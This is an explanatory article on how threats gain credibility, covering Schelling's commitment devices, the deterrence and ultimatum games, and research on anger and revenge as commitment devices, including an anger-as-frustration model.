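# How Emotions Enforce and Undo Human Threats, and What Changes When Machines Make Them

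## Why a threat needs something to enforce it

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless the other meets some demand. Parents threaten children, unions threaten employers with strikes, and governments threaten one another with tariffs and war. The systematic study of threats belongs mainly to game theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. Much of this work goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who began publishing on bargaining in the 1950s and later applied his ideas to nuclear strategy. Psychologists and evolutionary theorists took up the subject decades later, when it began to seem that certain human emotions help make threats effective.

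Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it. Workers who hold a long strike over a few cents an hour can lose more in wages than they could hope to win, and a driver who rams another car for refusing to give way damages his own. Anyone who understands this has a reason to ignore the threat.

The threatener announces a punishment, and the target is the one who would suffer it. Execution means carrying out the punishment after the threat has failed to deter. A threat is credible if the target has reason to believe the threatener would execute it if ignored. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) reserved the word "threat" for cases in which the threatener would plainly prefer not to act when the time came. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is giving what Schelling called a warning, because she would have every reason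 to call. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, and he may well doubt it because she would rather not shoot.

### The deterrence game

The deterrence game in *Credible Threats*, a draft paper on anger and communication (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), shows where the doubt comes from. The target moves first and either shares, which ends the game, or grabs. If the target grabs, the threatener either accepts the loss or punishes. Punishing wipes out both players' dollar earnings.

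| Course of play | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| Target shares | 7 | 13 |
| Target grabs, threatener accepts | 17 | 3 |
| Target grabs, threatener punishes | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that both players care only about money and that each knows this about the other. One can predict their choices by backward reasoning, which starts with the last decision and moves back to the first. The threatener decides last. After a grab, the threatener gets 3 dollars by accepting and nothing by punishing, so the threatener accepts. The target can work this out and grabs, because grabbing brings the target 17 dollars and sharing brings only 7. The threatener ends up with 3 dollars. If the target had expected the punishment, the target would have shared and the threatener would have received 13.

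In another pair of plans, the threatener plans to punish any grab, and the target, expecting this, shares. Neither player could gain by changing plans alone. If the target shares, the threatener never has to punish, so planning to do so leaves them no worse off than any other plan. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires every plan to be the player's best choice at each point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Punishing a grab fails that standard, and the only outcome that meets it is that the target grabs and the threatener accepts.

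Saying "if you grab, I will punish" beforehand makes no difference, because it doesn't change the threatener's payoffs of 3 dollars or nothing. Being sincere doesn't help much either. Schelling noted in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have sometimes bluffed, and have sometimes made threats in earnest but changed their minds when the time came to act. The threatener in the deterrence game could likewise mean the threat at the start and still prefer 3 dollars to nothing after the grab.

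A threat can work even if the target is not certain that the threatener will carry it out. In this game, if the target thinks the threatener will punish with probability *q*, grabbing earns 17 × (1 − *q*) dollars on average, while sharing earns a certain 7. A target who looks only at average earnings will share once *q* exceeds 10/17, or about 59 per cent.

Many real players will pay to punish, which backward reasoning from money alone rules out. When Dufwenberg and colleagues had people play this version for cash at Virginia Tech, threateners who could not send messages punished 38 per cent of grabs. Those who could send a free-form message beforehand, whether or not it contained a threat, punished 31 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without messages, threateners punished 65 per cent of grabs in a version where it cost them one dollar and 8 per cent in a version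 where it cost five. At a rate of 38 per cent, a grab still earned the target about 10.60 dollars on average, well above the 7 for sharing, so the threateners' willingness to punish was too weak to make grabbing unprofitable.

### Binding oneself

If the threatener lost the option of accepting, a grab would leave both players with nothing. The target would then compare 0 with 7 and share, so the threatener would be 10 dollars better off for having one choice fewer. Schelling (1956) stated the general principle as a paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he kept seeing it at work during the five years he then spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

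One example in Schelling's 1956 essay is a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars but wants to pay only 16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and holds out for more. If the buyer merely says that 16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000 dollars, and he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more. At a price of 17,000, he would gain 3,000 dollars on the house but lose 5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The same holds for any price above 16,000. Once the seller has seen the contract, he must choose between 16,000 dollars and no sale. Schelling allowed for one exception, a seller so enraged that he withholds the house out of spite.

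In his other well-known case, two drivers approach a crossing. If the first speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the second sees this, the second has to yield because only he can still prevent a crash. If the second driver doesn't notice, a crash is certain.

Both examples use what economists call a commitment device, meaning anything that binds a person in advance to an act they would otherwise have reason to avoid when the time comes. The buyer's bet also works in the deterrence game. Before the target moves, the threatener could sign a contract to pay a third party 4 dollars if she ever accepts a grab. Accepting would then leave her with 3 − 4 = −1 dollar and punishing would leave her with 0, so she would punish. Any forfeit above 3 dollars would work. The target sees the contract and shares, and the threatener collects 13 dollars without ever paying the forfeit. The contract has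 to be conditional, because a threatener who would destroy everything whatever the target did would give the target no reason to share. In his book, Schelling distinguishes a threat, which fixes a course of reaction, from an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action.

The device works only if the target knows about it in time and the threatener cannot get out of it, and both conditions are hard to meet. Schelling pointed out that in the house example, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party has reason to accept, because otherwise the seller can sell the house for 16,000 and leave him with nothing. The target can also commit first. If he has already bound himself to grab, he cannot give in to a threat, and a threatener who then binds herself as well only ensures that both lose.

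Schelling also pointed out that once a threat has failed, there is nothing left to deter, so the commitment is the only remaining reason to carry out the threat. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how, because different ways of backing out lead to different outcomes. A target who can foresee this will look for loopholes in advance. If the threatener can decide later whether the forbidden act really took place, or whether it was serious enough, the target can expect her to use that discretion to back out. Schelling therefore advised leaving as little as possible to judgement in carrying out a threat. If the threat still fails, a threatener who followed this advice has no way to avoid inflicting the punishment she announced.

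### Outside and inside devices

Contracts and forfeits bind a threatener from outside. So does burning the bridges behind one's own army, which makes retreat impossible, while a contract only makes it expensive. A disposition, or settled tendency, to want the punishment for its own sake can also bind a person from within. In the deterrence game, a threatener who values hurting a grabber at more than 3 dollars will punish without any contract, and a target who knows this will share.

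In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, the anthropologist Fessler and the philosopher Quintelier draw the same distinction, calling the two kinds objective and subjective commitment. A person who breaks an objective commitment faces a penalty from the outside world, such as the charge for emptying a retirement account early. A person with a subjective commitment values the course of action above the alternatives, and would only feel bad about abandoning it. Fessler and Quintelier imagine one bomber who acts out of outrage and another who has already recorded a farewell video and would face ostracism if he backed out. They suggest that the outraged man might falter at the critical moment and that the man with the video is more reliable. The cases are hypothetical and prove nothing by themselves, but they point to a weakness of inside devices. Feelings can change between making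 a threat and carrying it out, and other people cannot inspect them as they can inspect a contract.

Scholars disagree about whether an emotion should count as a commitment device. The economist Robert Frank, whose work in the 1980s brought emotions into the subject, thinks it should. Fessler and Quintelier object that a device is something a person does on purpose to keep a commitment, and that Frank's usage splits one person into a strategist and a separate self who has the feelings. Their objection is fair as a point about deliberate planning, but it matters less for explaining why threats work, because the target of a vengeful person has the same reason to be careful whether or not that person chose to be vengeful.

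Schelling saw the advantage of inside devices early. In the 1956 essay, he wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him 10 dollars is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A threatener might also pretend to want revenge so much that it outweighs the damage to himself, though Schelling thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful". *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer, storms out and slams the door. The buyer may think the seller would sooner lose the sale than give way, and may pay more. Anger is the inside device researchers have studied most closely in connection with threats.

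### The ultimatum game

The best-known evidence that people will punish at their own expense comes from an even simpler game, the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. The same backward reasoning applies here. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible.

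Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first ultimatum bargaining experiment in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recount that Güth wanted to avoid the face-to-face bargaining of earlier studies, where looks, talk and prior acquaintance could affect the result. Falk gives the figures in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The 21 proposers offered 37 per cent of the money on average, and seven offered an even split. When the experimenters repeated the game a week later with the now experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

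Many later experiments have confirmed this. According to Güth and Kocher, average offers in the standard game are around 40 to 50 per cent of the total, and responders almost always accept offers of that size. They accept smaller offers less often, and hardly ever accept offers much below 20 per cent. Random error cannot explain so many refusals of substantial sums, and neither can a wish to avoid waste, since a refusal destroys the whole amount.

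The high offers are harder to interpret. Given how often responders reject, a proposer earns most by offering between 40 and 50 per cent, so generous proposers may simply expect punishment and want to avoid it. In that case, the responder's readiness to reject acts as a credible threat that nobody has to voice. But proposers may also think an even split is fair, and the offers alone don't show which motive is at work. The amount of money seems to make little difference to proposers. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), a meta-analysis, found that larger stakes had an effect close to zero on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations). That result doesn't cover responders, who might still hesitate to reject a large sum.

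A threatener after a grab is in much the same position as a responder with a low offer. The grab leaves her 3 dollars out of 20, or 15 per cent, which responders in the ultimatum game would nearly always refuse. Yet the threateners at Virginia Tech accepted it more often than not. One likely reason is that the target's only alternative was to take 7 dollars and leave the threatener 13. Grabbing may therefore have looked less outrageous than a stingy offer from someone who could have proposed an even split. What people think they are due clearly matters in the ultimatum game too. When Güth and a colleague auctioned off the two roles, so that players had paid for their positions, even splits almost disappeared and responders typically got about a third.

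So people do carry out punishments that cost them money, though not reliably, and a theory of human threats has to explain what makes them do it. It also has to explain why others who fully intended to punish hold back when the time comes, because their anger has cooled or because they feel pity or guilt. Computer programs can now make and carry out threats too, and it is an open question whether anything in them corresponds to the emotions that lead people to punish or to hold back.

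## Anger and vengeance as commitment devices

Schelling showed why a binding commitment is valuable to a threatener, but he mostly assumed that she had some way to bind herself. Dufwenberg and colleagues make the same criticism of a 1992 paper by Klein and O'Flaherty that formalizes some of Schelling's ideas. In his 1987 essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed that emotions could bind her. Frank's 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* made the idea widely known.

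### A temper that pays

*Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) summarizes Frank's proposal. A person who calmly weighs the consequences will often let a cheat go, because punishing him would leave her worse off and wouldn't undo the harm. Anger makes her punish him anyway. Guilt similarly helps people keep promises by stopping them from cheating when they would gain from it.

Suppose two threateners play the deterrence game, one calculating and one vengeful, and the target knows which is which. After a grab, the vengeful threatener does worse, because she destroys everything while the calculating one keeps her 3 dollars. The target can foresee this, so he grabs from the calculating threatener, who ends up with 3 dollars, and shares with the vengeful one, who ends up with 13. The vengeful threatener never has to punish anybody, and she would lose money because of her temper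 only if a target misjudged her or didn't care what she did.

A reviewer of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books noted that this looks paradoxical, since calculating, selfish people would regularly do worse for themselves than impulsive, emotional ones. The paradox disappears if we separate the value of a disposition from the value of the acts it leads to. In this game, each act of revenge costs 3 dollars, while being known as someone who would take revenge gains 10.

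Frank's account also covers promises. Prospect magazine retells one of Schelling's puzzles, in which a kidnapper would like to release his victim but knows that nothing will stop her from going to the police. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could inform on the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. According to Frank, people in ordinary life can make believable promises more easily because their feelings bind them and others can often tell.

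Frank argues, as Collins reports it, that people need anger because they give too much weight to the present. The benefits of being known as someone who retaliates arrive later and seem small next to the difficulty of punishing someone today, whereas anger supplies a motive right away. A far-sighted person might not need anger, because she could punish offenders purely for the sake of her reputation. People could in principle have evolved more patience instead, but evolution works on existing traits. If heavy discounting of the future once served people well, emotions that counteracted it may have evolved more easily than a new kind of foresight. Collins gives an account of this kind about the growth of complex societies and admits that it might not be true.

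Not every strong feeling towards another person works as a commitment device. In *The Affections and the Passions*, Hirshleifer (1993) distinguished affections, which are lasting goodwill or ill will towards particular people, from passions, which are sudden reactions to what someone has just done. He argued that either can lead a selfish person to cooperate, within limits, and used Shakespeare's King Lear as an example of goodwill failing.

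The deterrence game shows one such limit for ill will. Suppose the threatener steadily dislikes the target and values each dollar he loses at *w* dollars. After a grab, punishing costs her 3 dollars and costs him 17, so she punishes if 17*w* is greater than 3, or *w* is above about 0.18. Now suppose the rules also let her destroy the money after he has shared. That would cost her 13 dollars and him 7, so she would do it if *w* were above about 1.86. A moderate dislike therefore deters grabbing, but an extreme hatred doesn't, because the target would lose everything either way and might as well grab. Anger that only a grab can set off has no such upper limit.

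Frank (1993), in *The Strategic Role of the Emotions*, presented the theory to sociologists as a bridge between their field and economics. He argued that it starts from individuals and their interests but still helps explain why people so often put a group's interests above their own.

### When vengeful people do better than calculating ones

An emotion that helps someone in a one-time game between people who know each other's characters might still die out over generations. According to Hirshleifer, it survives only if the emotional person comes out ahead in material payoff, not counting the satisfaction of revenge. Someone who enjoys getting even but always ends up poorer for it will lose ground to people who don't bother.

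Werner Güth, who ran the first ultimatum experiment, turned this condition into a method with several co-authors, beginning with Menahem Yaari in 1992. In their "indirect evolutionary approach", selection acts on people's preferences only through the choices they lead to. The modeller first works out how people with given preferences would play, counting their wish for revenge as well as their wish for money. The modeller then adds up only the material payoffs and assumes that the types who earn more become more common.

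In one version of the deterrence game, some threateners are vengeful and always punish a grab, while the rest are calculating and always accept it. The target recognises which type he is facing with probability *p*. Otherwise he knows only how common each type is, and he grabs unless at least 59 per cent of threateners are vengeful, the level at which sharing becomes the better bet.

| Average earnings | Vengeful types rare | Vengeful types above 59 per cent |
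|---|---|---|
| Vengeful threatener | 13*p* | 13 |
| Calculating threatener | 3 | 13 − 10*p* |

When vengeful people are rare, the target grabs from everyone whose type he can't recognise. A vengeful threatener gets 13 dollars if he recognises her and nothing if he doesn't, so she averages 13*p* dollars, where *p* is the probability that he recognises her. A calculating threatener always gets 3 dollars. The vengeful type earns more only if targets recognise her more than about 23 per cent of the time. If they never do, she earns nothing and her type disappears.

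Once vengeful people are common, the target shares with anyone whose type he can't identify, so calculating threateners benefit from other people's vengefulness. They do worse than vengeful people only when the target recognizes them as calculating, but even a small chance of that leaves the vengeful ahead. A vengeful temper can therefore spread only if other people notice it, but this matters much less once it is common.

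Some targets will grab no matter what response they expect, because they are reckless or have committed themselves first. If one target in five behaves like this, the vengeful type has to carry out her threat more often, and she loses by it each time. Targets must then recognise her at least 29 per cent of the time for her type to become established when it is rare. Even when her type is common, they must recognise her at least 7.5 per cent of the time for it to stay ahead.

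*Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower* gives a more general result, based on a model of anger as a response to disappointed expectations. In games where one player leads and the other follows, a follower prone to anger always does at least as well materially as one who is not. In the deterrence game, this holds for a threatener whose temper the target knows, but not for one whose temper the target neither sees nor expects.

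It is hard to establish whether vengeful people have left more descendants. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more wives and children than men who had not. Stephen Beckerman and colleagues reported in 2009 that among the Waorani of Ecuador, a people with a long history of revenge killing, the more aggressive men had fewer children who survived to adulthood. The results may differ because the feuds lasted for different lengths of time. In the deterrence game, this may mean that Waorani raiders faced too many enemies whom no threat would stop.

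### Revenge as a lesson to the offender

In Frank's account, an avenger gains nothing from the act itself. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), think she does gain something, because the person she punishes and anyone who hears about it will be more careful with her in future.

McCullough and colleagues collect estimates that the desire for revenge plays a part in 10 to 20 per cent of homicides worldwide, 61 per cent of school shootings and 27 per cent of bombings. They compare this desire with coughing, which is unpleasant but part of the body's defences, whereas many philosophers and therapists have concluded that it is a kind of sickness that forgiveness cures. They define revenge as harming someone, or withholding a benefit from them, in response to harm, because of a mental system that evolved to deter such treatment. A judge who sentences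 a thief isn't taking revenge in this sense. McCullough and colleagues also propose a second system, for forgiveness, which protects valuable relationships from the revenge system.

Their account depends on a quantity called the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much weight one person gives to another's interests. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017), in *The grammar of anger*, write the threshold for person X towards person Y as follows:

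WTR = benefit to X ÷ cost to Y

X will harm Y if the benefit to X, divided by the loss to Y, is at least this threshold, and will refrain otherwise. With a threshold of 1/2, X would impose a loss of 2 on Y to gain 1, but would not impose a loss of 9 to gain 4. A threshold of 1 means that X cares about Y's interests as much as his own. The threshold can also be negative, in which case X will accept a loss to make Y worse off.

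A person may have two such ratios for the same individual. McCullough and colleagues describe an employee who treats a feared colleague with great care at work but disparages him in private. The careful treatment reflects what the colleague could do in return, and the disparagement reflects how much the employee actually cares about him. Revenge affects the first ratio by making other people wary of the avenger, though nobody expects it to make them fond of her.

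Revenge also depends on what the harm reveals about how much the other person cares. An accident reveals nothing about this, so it gives no reason for revenge. Parents put up with enormous burdens from their children because they never expected their children to put them first.

Sell and colleagues explain anger with the same ratio. In their theory, a person becomes angry when someone's behaviour shows a lower ratio towards her than she thinks she is entitled to, and her anger is a way of bargaining for a higher one. She signals to a friend that she will do less for him unless he treats her better, but she threatens to hurt someone with whom she has no reason to cooperate.

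Several ordinary features of anger fit this account. Angry people seek out the person who offended them and demand an explanation. Most anger doesn't lead to violence, and when it does, the violence usually begins with signals, stops if the other person backs down and gets worse if he retaliates. A sincere apology often ends a quarrel even without compensation, which would be odd if the angry person only wanted to recover what she had lost.

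Sell and colleagues tested their theory in 23 experiments in the United States, Australia, Turkey, Romania, India and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They gave people short stories about one person harming another. In all six cultures, people judged that the victim would be angrier if the harm was large, if the offender had gained little by it, or if he had known whom he was harming. When people imagined being the offender, they tended to argue that the harm was small, that they had badly needed the benefit or that they hadn't known who would suffer. The agreement is impressive, but people who understand anger well could make these judgements about imagined quarrels without being angry themselves.

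The theory also suggests why a grab in the deterrence game might provoke less anger than one would expect. The target gains 10 dollars and the threatener loses 10, so only a target who valued her money as highly as his own would hold back. Few people expect that from a stranger, and most of the threateners at Virginia Tech did accept the grab. If the theory is right, they would be angrier at a target who cost them 10 dollars to gain 2. A threatener who punishes pays 3 dollars to take 17 from the target, so her own ratio must be negative, below about −0.18.

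These accounts differ from Frank's about what happens after a threat has failed. In Frank's, the threatener has nothing left to gain by carrying it out, and does so at a pure loss because she is angry. If McCullough and colleagues are right, punishing the offender has a later benefit, because he and others treat her better. A threat of revenge would then be closer to what Schelling called a warning, if the two will meet again or others are watching. The avenger needn't be aware of these benefits.

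### Punishment that can teach nothing

Punishment can change an offender's future behaviour only if he finds out about it. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, used this to separate two motives for punishing. Ordinary punishment hurts the offender and also tells him that he has broken a rule, so an onlooker can't tell whether the punisher wanted to hurt him or to teach him. Crockett and colleagues let people pay for a hidden punishment that reduced the offender's earnings without his knowledge.

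Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid to punish offenders in secret, although this couldn't change anyone's behaviour. But *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* reports that Crockett's participants were more likely to punish when the offender would know about it, and cites other work in which people's satisfaction after punishing depended on how it affected the offender. People seem to care about both retribution and teaching the offender a lesson.

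Hidden punishment supports the theory that a desire for vengeance can make threats credible. If a threatener punishes only when there is something to gain, a clever target can look for occasions when the threatener would back down. A threatener who wants the offender to suffer regardless gives the target no such occasions.

It is less clear what hidden punishment implies for the claim that revenge evolved as a deterrent. One reply is that a mental system can serve a purpose that the person neither knows nor checks. Reed and DeScioli point out that people are disgusted by a dead cockroach even if they know it has been sterilised, although disgust presumably evolved to protect them from infection. Similarly, people may still want revenge when it can deter no one. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to test with experiments of this kind, because either result would fit.

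Krasnow et al. (2016) apply similar reasoning to people who punish on behalf of others. In the third-party-punishment game, people often spend real money, anonymously, to punish a stranger for mistreating another stranger. A common explanation is that such punishment exists to maintain a cooperative society. Krasnow et al. tested an alternative explanation, that it comes from a psychology that evolved to protect the punisher's own interests.

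A dislike of inequality could also explain some costly punishment. Punishing a grab replaces a split of 17 dollars to 3 with nothing for either person, and someone who simply hated having less than the other would choose that too. But people also punish those who harm them deliberately when the punishment can't make the two sides equal, which suggests that resentment is part of the motive.

Punishment can also deter people before anyone has seen it happen. In one experiment with a common fund, players could pay to punish each other, but nobody learned who had punished whom until the end of the session. Players still punished, and the others kept contributing, perhaps because they correctly expected shirkers to be punished, which is the kind of expectation a threat depends on.

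### Faking it

If a known temper is worth 10 dollars, calm people have a reason to fake one. A third kind of threatener acts furious but accepts the loss after a grab. If the target can't tell she is pretending, he shares and she collects 13 dollars, as the vengeful threatener does. If he grabs anyway, she keeps 3 dollars while the vengeful threatener gets nothing. Pretending never earns less than real anger and sometimes earns more, so pretenders should multiply. Once fewer than 59 per cent of the people who look angry really are, the target does better to ignore all displays of anger, and the people who are really angry lose the protection it gave them.

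Frank replied that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to copy, people would have started ignoring them long ago. In the deterrence game, a display of anger would stay reliable if showing anger cost a calm person more than the 10 dollars she stood to gain by faking it, but cost an angry person little or nothing.

Collins isn't convinced that faking is so hard. Many psychopaths manage to seem trustworthy, and if fakers do badly because people eventually find them out, then reputation explains their failure and the signal matters less than Frank thought. He does accept Frank's prediction of a stable mixture of types. Cheats do well when almost everyone is honest, because nobody bothers to check. When almost everyone cheats, the few honest people take great trouble to find one another and gain by dealing together. The same ought to hold for anger, with genuine hotheads and pretenders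 coexisting.

In a 2014 paper, *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and the psychologist Steven Pinker tested whether an angry face makes a threat more believable. Participants played an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before proposing a split, each proposer saw a written demand from the responder and a short video of her face. The responder was an actress trained to look either angry or neutral.

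In one condition, the responder demanded half the money. This threat was already credible, because responders often reject offers of less than half. In the other, she demanded 70 per cent and said she would accept nothing less. Proposers had good reason to doubt this, because a responder who rejected an even split would lose 50 cents.

Proposers facing the 70 per cent demand offered more on average if the face was angry, but the face made no difference with the 50 per cent demand. Reed and DeScioli argue that if angry faces worked by frightening people or making them feel bad, they should have raised offers in both cases, so the anger must have made the doubtful threat easier to believe. This is reasonable, but proposers facing the 50 per cent demand may already have intended to offer half, in which case they had no reason to go higher however angry the face was.

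The experiment does not establish the published abstract's conclusion that angry expressions are honest signals. That would require evidence that people who look angry reject more offers. The proposers were responding to an actress following a script, so the result equally shows that a trained performer can raise offers by looking angry. Reed and DeScioli report some evidence that smiles are honest signals. They filmed people talking before a game in which each could cooperate or take advantage of the other, and those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether their smiles were forced or heartfelt. The people they smiled at were not reliably more cooperative.

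People can also change their facial expressions to suit their interests. In *The Strategic Display of Emotions* (Chen, Hopfensitz and colleagues, 2019), managers chose one of two workers for a task after looking at pictures of both. Workers posed differently depending on whether they wanted the task, and they benefited from doing so, although they didn't take full advantage of it.

Faking anger can backfire, however. *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) compared negotiators who showed anger they did not feel with others who showed no emotion. Opponents trusted the fakers less and demanded more from them. When negotiators first made themselves feel the anger they showed, opponents demanded less. This is close to what Frank's argument requires, since it suggests that people can often detect faked anger and will penalise it. An earlier study, *Expressing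 anger in conflict* (van Kleef and Côté, 2007), examined anger that the other side considered inappropriate. Negotiators in a weak position gave way to it anyway, while those in a strong position wanted revenge and became harder to deal with. An angry threat can therefore make its target angry too, and he may then want to grab what is in dispute even at a loss.

### Angry leaders

Most of these experiments involved small sums and strangers. *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon, 2024) asks whether anger also makes political leaders' threats more credible. Earlier scholars had mostly studied the circumstances in which leaders made threats. One prominent theory holds that leaders lose support at home if they threaten war in public and then back down, and that democracies should make more believable threats because their voters can more easily punish a leader for this.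 But Yoon points out that between 1918 and 2001, threats meant to change other states' behaviour succeeded 36 per cent of the time when they came from the United States, Britain and France, and 58 per cent of the time when they came from the Soviet Union. Type of government also cannot explain why Iraq ignored American threats in 1990 and 2003 but believed them in 1994.

Yoon collected public statements that leaders made during international crises between 1946 and 1996 and labelled them by hand for threats and expressions of anger. Threats were more effective when the leader also expressed more anger. Leaders may be angrier about issues they would fight for anyway, so the anger might only reflect how much they care and add nothing to the threat. Yoon tried to account for this statistically and also ran randomised experiments, which don't have the problem. Participants who read about an angry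 adversary thought him more willing to use force, largely because they thought he cared less about the cost of fighting.

In the other experiment, a leader's anger made people at home more concerned about their country's reputation. This is a second way anger can bind a leader, and it works even if the anger is an act. If he rages in public and then does nothing, he suffers politically, much as the house buyer in Schelling's example forfeits his 5,000 dollars. Most presidents and prime ministers speak from prepared texts, so this may be the more important mechanism for them. However, survey participants are not heads of government, and a foreign ministry with its own intelligence reports may give a speech less attention.

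### Objections to the theory

In *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (2004), the philosophers Ross and Dumouchel accept that Frank found something real but think he explained it wrongly. They read him as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, which concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even though she would do better by cheating them. Ross and Dumouchel agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that no consistent mathematics can describe this. In a properly written game, the payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If she prefers to cooperate, the payoffs were wrong and she was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

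The objection is sound, but it is a smaller problem for threats than for promises between selfish people. A threatener who values hurting a grabber at more than 3 dollars prefers to punish him, so nobody has to act against their own preferences. The indirect evolutionary approach handles the remaining difficulty by treating what people want separately from what they earn.

Ross and Dumouchel propose a replacement theory, in which emotions are social signals rather than inner states. A culture settles the meaning of these signals over time, and they help people agree on what kind of game they are playing. They argue that emotions can act as commitment devices in assurance games, such as a hunt in which two people would both prefer to catch a large animal together, but each would rather hunt alone than be let down. Neither hunter has any reason to mislead the other, so a signal is enough for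 them to cooperate.

Threats are different because a calm person who makes one wants the target to think she is angry. The revised theory therefore explains less about threats than Frank's did. Sell and colleagues also collect evidence against the view that anger is mainly a matter of convention. Children born blind make normal angry faces, and infants respond to such faces by six months. Culture may still determine which offences deserve anger and how much of it people can show.

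Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, has different doubts. He defines revenge as an attempt, at some cost or risk, to make people suffer because they have made one suffer. By this definition, the reason for revenge is the past injury, not deterrence. In *Emotions and Economic Theory*, Elster (1998) also asked whether people can choose to have an emotion because it would be useful. If they can't, then anger is a cause of what they do, and calling it a strategy is misleading. Fessler and Quintelier object to the word "device" on similar grounds.

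Defenders of the theory can agree that the angry person has no strategy, because natural selection can give a feeling a function without anybody choosing it. Reed and DeScioli compare anger with the fear of heights that keeps some people off aeroplanes. The fear serves to protect them, and it persists even though they believe flying is safe. This defence needs evidence that selection did give anger such a function, and McCullough and colleagues accept this. They write that the hypothesis is in trouble if the mental systems behind revenge lack the features a deterrent would need.

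Elster also asked what happens when an emotion conflicts with self-interest. In the Virginia Tech experiments, threateners punished far less often when it cost them more. Most people seem to weigh their anger against the money rather than let it override all calculation, which makes anger a weaker commitment than a contract with a large enough forfeit. A target may therefore not need to fear punishment if they can make it more expensive.

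Zizzo (2008), in *Anger and economic rationality*, argues that it makes no sense to call anger rational or irrational if it can be described as a stable preference, like a taste for coffee. In his view, the real difficulties are that anger affects how people think and makes their preferences inconsistent over time. The second is a particular problem for the commitment theory, because a threatener who is furious when the target grabs, but has to wait a week to punish him, may by then prefer to have the 3 dollars.

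## How a broken expectation turns into punishment

Frank and the evolutionary modellers treat temper as a fixed trait, so a vengeful threatener punishes every grab. But anger also depends on what people expected. A passenger who knows that the bus always runs late minds the wait less than one who trusted the timetable. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019) built a model of anger on this idea in *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower Games*. They started from the 1939 frustration-aggression hypothesis of the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues, which holds that people become aggressive when something keeps them from a goal.

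### Frustration and the anger weight

A player's frustration in the model is the gap between the payoff she expected and the best payoff still open to her:

frustration = expected payoff − best payoff still open

If the gap is negative, frustration is zero. The expected payoff is an average over everything she thought might happen, weighted by how likely she thought it, and it takes account of what she planned to do herself. When she has to choose, she picks the action with the highest utility:

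utility = own money − θ × frustration × other player's money

The number θ is her anger weight. If it is zero, she cares only about her own money. If it is positive, each dollar the other player keeps bothers her more as her frustration grows. Nobody can be frustrated before anything has happened, so whoever moves first tries to earn as much as possible.

Suppose the threatener in the deterrence game was sure that the target would share. She expected 13 dollars, and after a grab she can get at most 3, so her frustration is 10. If she accepts, the target keeps 17 dollars and her utility is 3 − θ × 10 × 17, or 3 − 170θ. If she punishes, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. She therefore punishes if θ is greater than 3/170, or about 0.018. This threshold is small because the formula multiplies θ by her frustration. At the threshold, she would give up about 18 cents to take a dollar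 from the target, the same rate at which a steady dislike would make her punish.

Now suppose she expected the grab and planned to accept it. She can still have the 3 dollars she expected, so her frustration is zero and she accepts, however large θ is. Most people fall between these cases. The table shows how large θ must be for a threatener to punish a grab she had planned to accept.

| Chance of sharing she expected | Payoff she expected | Frustration after a grab | She punishes if θ exceeds |
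|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 3.00 | 0 | no value is enough |
| 25 per cent | 5.50 | 2.50 | 0.071 |
| 50 per cent | 8.00 | 5.00 | 0.035 |
| 100 per cent | 13.00 | 10.00 | 0.018 |

Battigalli and colleagues noticed that a person's own plan affects her anger. Someone who plans to punish a grab expects less money than someone who plans to accept it, so the grab disappoints her less. A threatener with θ = 0.04 might think the target is as likely to share as to grab. If she plans to accept, her frustration after a grab is 5, which is enough to make her punish. If she plans to punish, she expects only $6.50, so her frustration is 3.50 and she would rather accept. She can't keep to either plan, only to one in which she punishes about 39 per cent of the time.

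### Two ways to play the same game

An equilibrium of this model is a way of playing in which all players have correct expectations and make their best available choice at each move. If θ is above 0.018 and both players know it, the deterrence game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. In one, the threatener expects 13 dollars and would punish a grab, so the target shares. In the other, she expects a grab and accepts it, so the target grabs.

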